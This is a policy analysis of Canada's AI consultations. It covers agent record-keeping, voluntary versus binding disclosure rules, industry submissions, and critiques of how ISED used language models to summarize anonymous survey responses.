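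Companies have an understandable reason to resist record-keeping duties, since a detailed log can help a customer sue them. ISED makes a similar point about AI incidents, saying that fear of liability gives firms a strong incentive to stay silent. It describes how aviation encourages people to report safety problems by keeping reports confidential and shielding participants from most liability. A similar arrangement could help a regulator find out that several shopping agents confuse package sizes, but it would not help a buyer who wants a refund, because the record she needs would be confidential. Rules for agents may therefore need both confidential reporting to spot patterns and a separate right for users to see their own logs.

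Miller Thomson was less tentative about agents than ISED, telling its clients that reliable records of what an agent did, when, and on whose authority may become more important.

### Binding rules or voluntary ones

Geist wants a statute. OpenMedia wants rules in place before harm occurs, with stricter ones for riskier systems and a ban on clearly harmful and manipulative behaviour. The bar association's sections prefer to combine risk-based notices and clearer rules on liability, records and data protection with international standards, guidance, procurement requirements, research funding and literacy programs that go beyond general awareness of AI.

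Business groups and AI companies had mostly asked for lighter rules in earlier processes:

- The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED)*, on the proposal that became the Code, asked the government to keep it voluntary and non-binding until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act became law.
- The Canadian Bankers Association's *CBA Recommendations on Bill C‑27 Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* called for a flexible framework based on risk.
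- In March 2024, Cohere asked for amendments to the same act that would match duties to each company's role, work with foreign rules and avoid burdens that fall hardest on Canadian start-ups.
- In October 2025, CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, urged Canada in its comments on the national strategy not to put unnecessary barriers in the way of cross-border collaboration.

The Chamber's members wanted the Code to be voluntary for the time being, but they also said generative AI needed rules, and they expected a statute to follow. That act never passed. Their submission therefore doesn't support leaving disclosure voluntary forever, and it doesn't show what they would accept in 2026.

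Nearly all respondents supported a "risk-based" approach, perhaps because the term commits them to little. Cohere used it to argue for rules that impose no unnecessary burden. OpenMedia included outright bans for the highest risks. The bar association's sections used it mainly to decide when people need a notice. ISED could accurately report broad support for a risk-based approach even though respondents disagreed about almost every chatbot it would cover.

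Supporters of voluntary rules can fairly argue that the technology changes faster than statutes do. A law written for chatbots in 2022 would have been of little use for regulating shopping agents. Guidance is also easier to correct if it burdens small firms for no benefit. ISED reports that drafters of a European code of practice removed or simplified some labelling requirements for AI-generated content after concerns about compliance costs.

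But those arguments support making the details flexible more than they support making the duty voluntary. A statute could set the basic duties without mentioning any particular technology. Voluntary commitments also attract the firms least likely to cause trouble. A company that profits when customers mistake its chatbot for an employee has no reason to sign the Code. The government's certification program would have the same weakness if it stayed voluntary.

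CCIA's concern about barriers is a reason to keep a Canadian notice rule compatible with the EU's and to avoid a special Canadian format for agents' logs, but it is not necessarily a reason to do nothing.

Many respondents to the 2025 strategy consultation had favoured binding rules. Scassa, who teaches law at the University of Ottawa, found calls for strict regulation, penalties and strict liability laws in ISED's summary of their answers. Yet the summary's conclusion reported a general consensus around certification standards, independent audits and literacy programs, and discussed regulation only in terms of clarity and simpler frameworks. Scassa called this "a rather convenient consensus" because the government was probably heading that way already.

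### Whether ISED can tell who answered, and what they said

Critics of the 2025 consultation distrusted its process as well as its conclusion. Matt Hatfield (2026), OpenMedia's executive director, pointed out in *The need to prepare Canada's democratic systems for the age of AI*, his opening remarks to a Senate committee on April 15, that Solomon's office had received 11,300 responses without asking for identifying details. He said nobody could know how many came from real Canadians or legitimate organizations and how many from AI agents. ISED had then used AI tools to summarize the responses, and he wondered whether any human in government had read a single word written by a Canadian.

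Hatfield had no evidence that agents had flooded the consultation. He cited an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that AI was creating 52% of new internet content in 2025, up from less than 10% before ChatGPT. Much of that content exists to attract advertising, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people would send an agent to fill in a government survey. It is harder to dispute his narrower point that ISED can't show agents were absent if it collected nothing that could distinguish them from people.

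The figures on participants are self-reported. According to ISED's *Summary of Inputs* (2026), 83% of those who used the online form answered as individuals and 17% for an organization. About 52% called themselves interested Canadians, 19% business representatives, 13% academics or researchers, and 3% representatives of industry associations, though an AI agent could have selected any of these categories. ISED's breakdown by sector appears to cover only the 1,860 participants, about one in six, who named the sector they worked in.

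ISED's account of its method partly answers Hatfield's question about human readers. According to Scassa, the department used language models to clean the survey responses and sort them into themes and subthemes, and people checked that the system put at least 90% of responses under the right intent. ISED said it had consulted research experts and followed federal guidance on generative AI, and that the final report combined human writing with extracts from the AI's output. People in government must therefore have read some of the responses, but this account does not establish that anyone read all of them.

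At a 90% success rate, the system could put more than 1,100 of the 11,300 responses in the wrong category. If the mistakes were random, many would cancel out in the totals. But if the system regularly filed demands for penalties under a mild heading such as "governance", the summary would understate support for binding law. ISED could address this by publishing the error rate for each category, especially those that separate legislation from guidance.

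Geist ran the task force members' reports through two language models and found that the models' analysis differed from ISED's. He concluded that the department had not given the public the full picture and had softened disagreements. His comparison does not prove that ISED's version was wrong, because two models can summarize the same report differently and his may have missed things too. Scassa adds that people also put a favourable spin on consultation results, but she worries that a technical description of the AI process can make the outcome seem more objective than it is.

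She credits ISED with making the criticism possible. The department disclosed its use of AI and published the raw responses and the task force reports, so researchers didn't have to wait months for access-to-information requests. Few government departments have let outsiders check their work this closely, and doing so is a better safeguard than promising that staff read everything. She thinks it should become standard practice.

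Some organizations had lost confidence in the consultation before ISED released any results. In an open letter, civil society groups and individuals criticized the 30-day deadline, the makeup of the task force and survey questions they considered biased, and said they would boycott the process. A group of 160 civil society organizations launched a rival People's Consultation on AI. One of them, the civil liberties coalition ICLMG (2026), submitted its response on March 23. Organizers planned to send the submissions to the government. If the strongest critics stayed away from the official consultation, ISED's summary would have shown more agreement than existed in the country, even with error-free software.

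ISED allowed two months for the transparency consultation instead of one, which gave small organizations more time, although much of it fell in the summer. The online survey was again anonymous, and the department again reserved the right to process the answers with AI. Anonymity allows an employee to report, without risking her job, that her company gives its chatbots human names to pass them off as people. But one person's AI agent could also submit hundreds of answers, and by 2026 such agents were cheaper and easier to obtain.

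Hatfield proposes a public tool that would verify that participants are real Canadian residents without harvesting their personal data, and would keep a tamper-proof record of submissions. He cites Estonia as a leader in this area. Such a tool could reassure the public, but it would not stop residents from having an AI agent write their answers, and a badly designed one could discourage people who distrust the government. It would also not be ready before ISED's next report.

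In the meantime, the department can avoid treating the number of responses as a vote. Campaigns sent governments thousands of identical letters long before AI, and Hatfield's organization supplies templates that supporters can send unchanged. A good argument from a single dealership about what its supplier's chatbot can display helps someone drafting a rule more than 500 copies of "label all AI". ISED could publish the 2026 responses, as it did the 2025 ones, and show the category its software gave each one. Researchers could then look for clusters of near-identical answers and check whether the software had filed calls for a binding notice rule under guidance.
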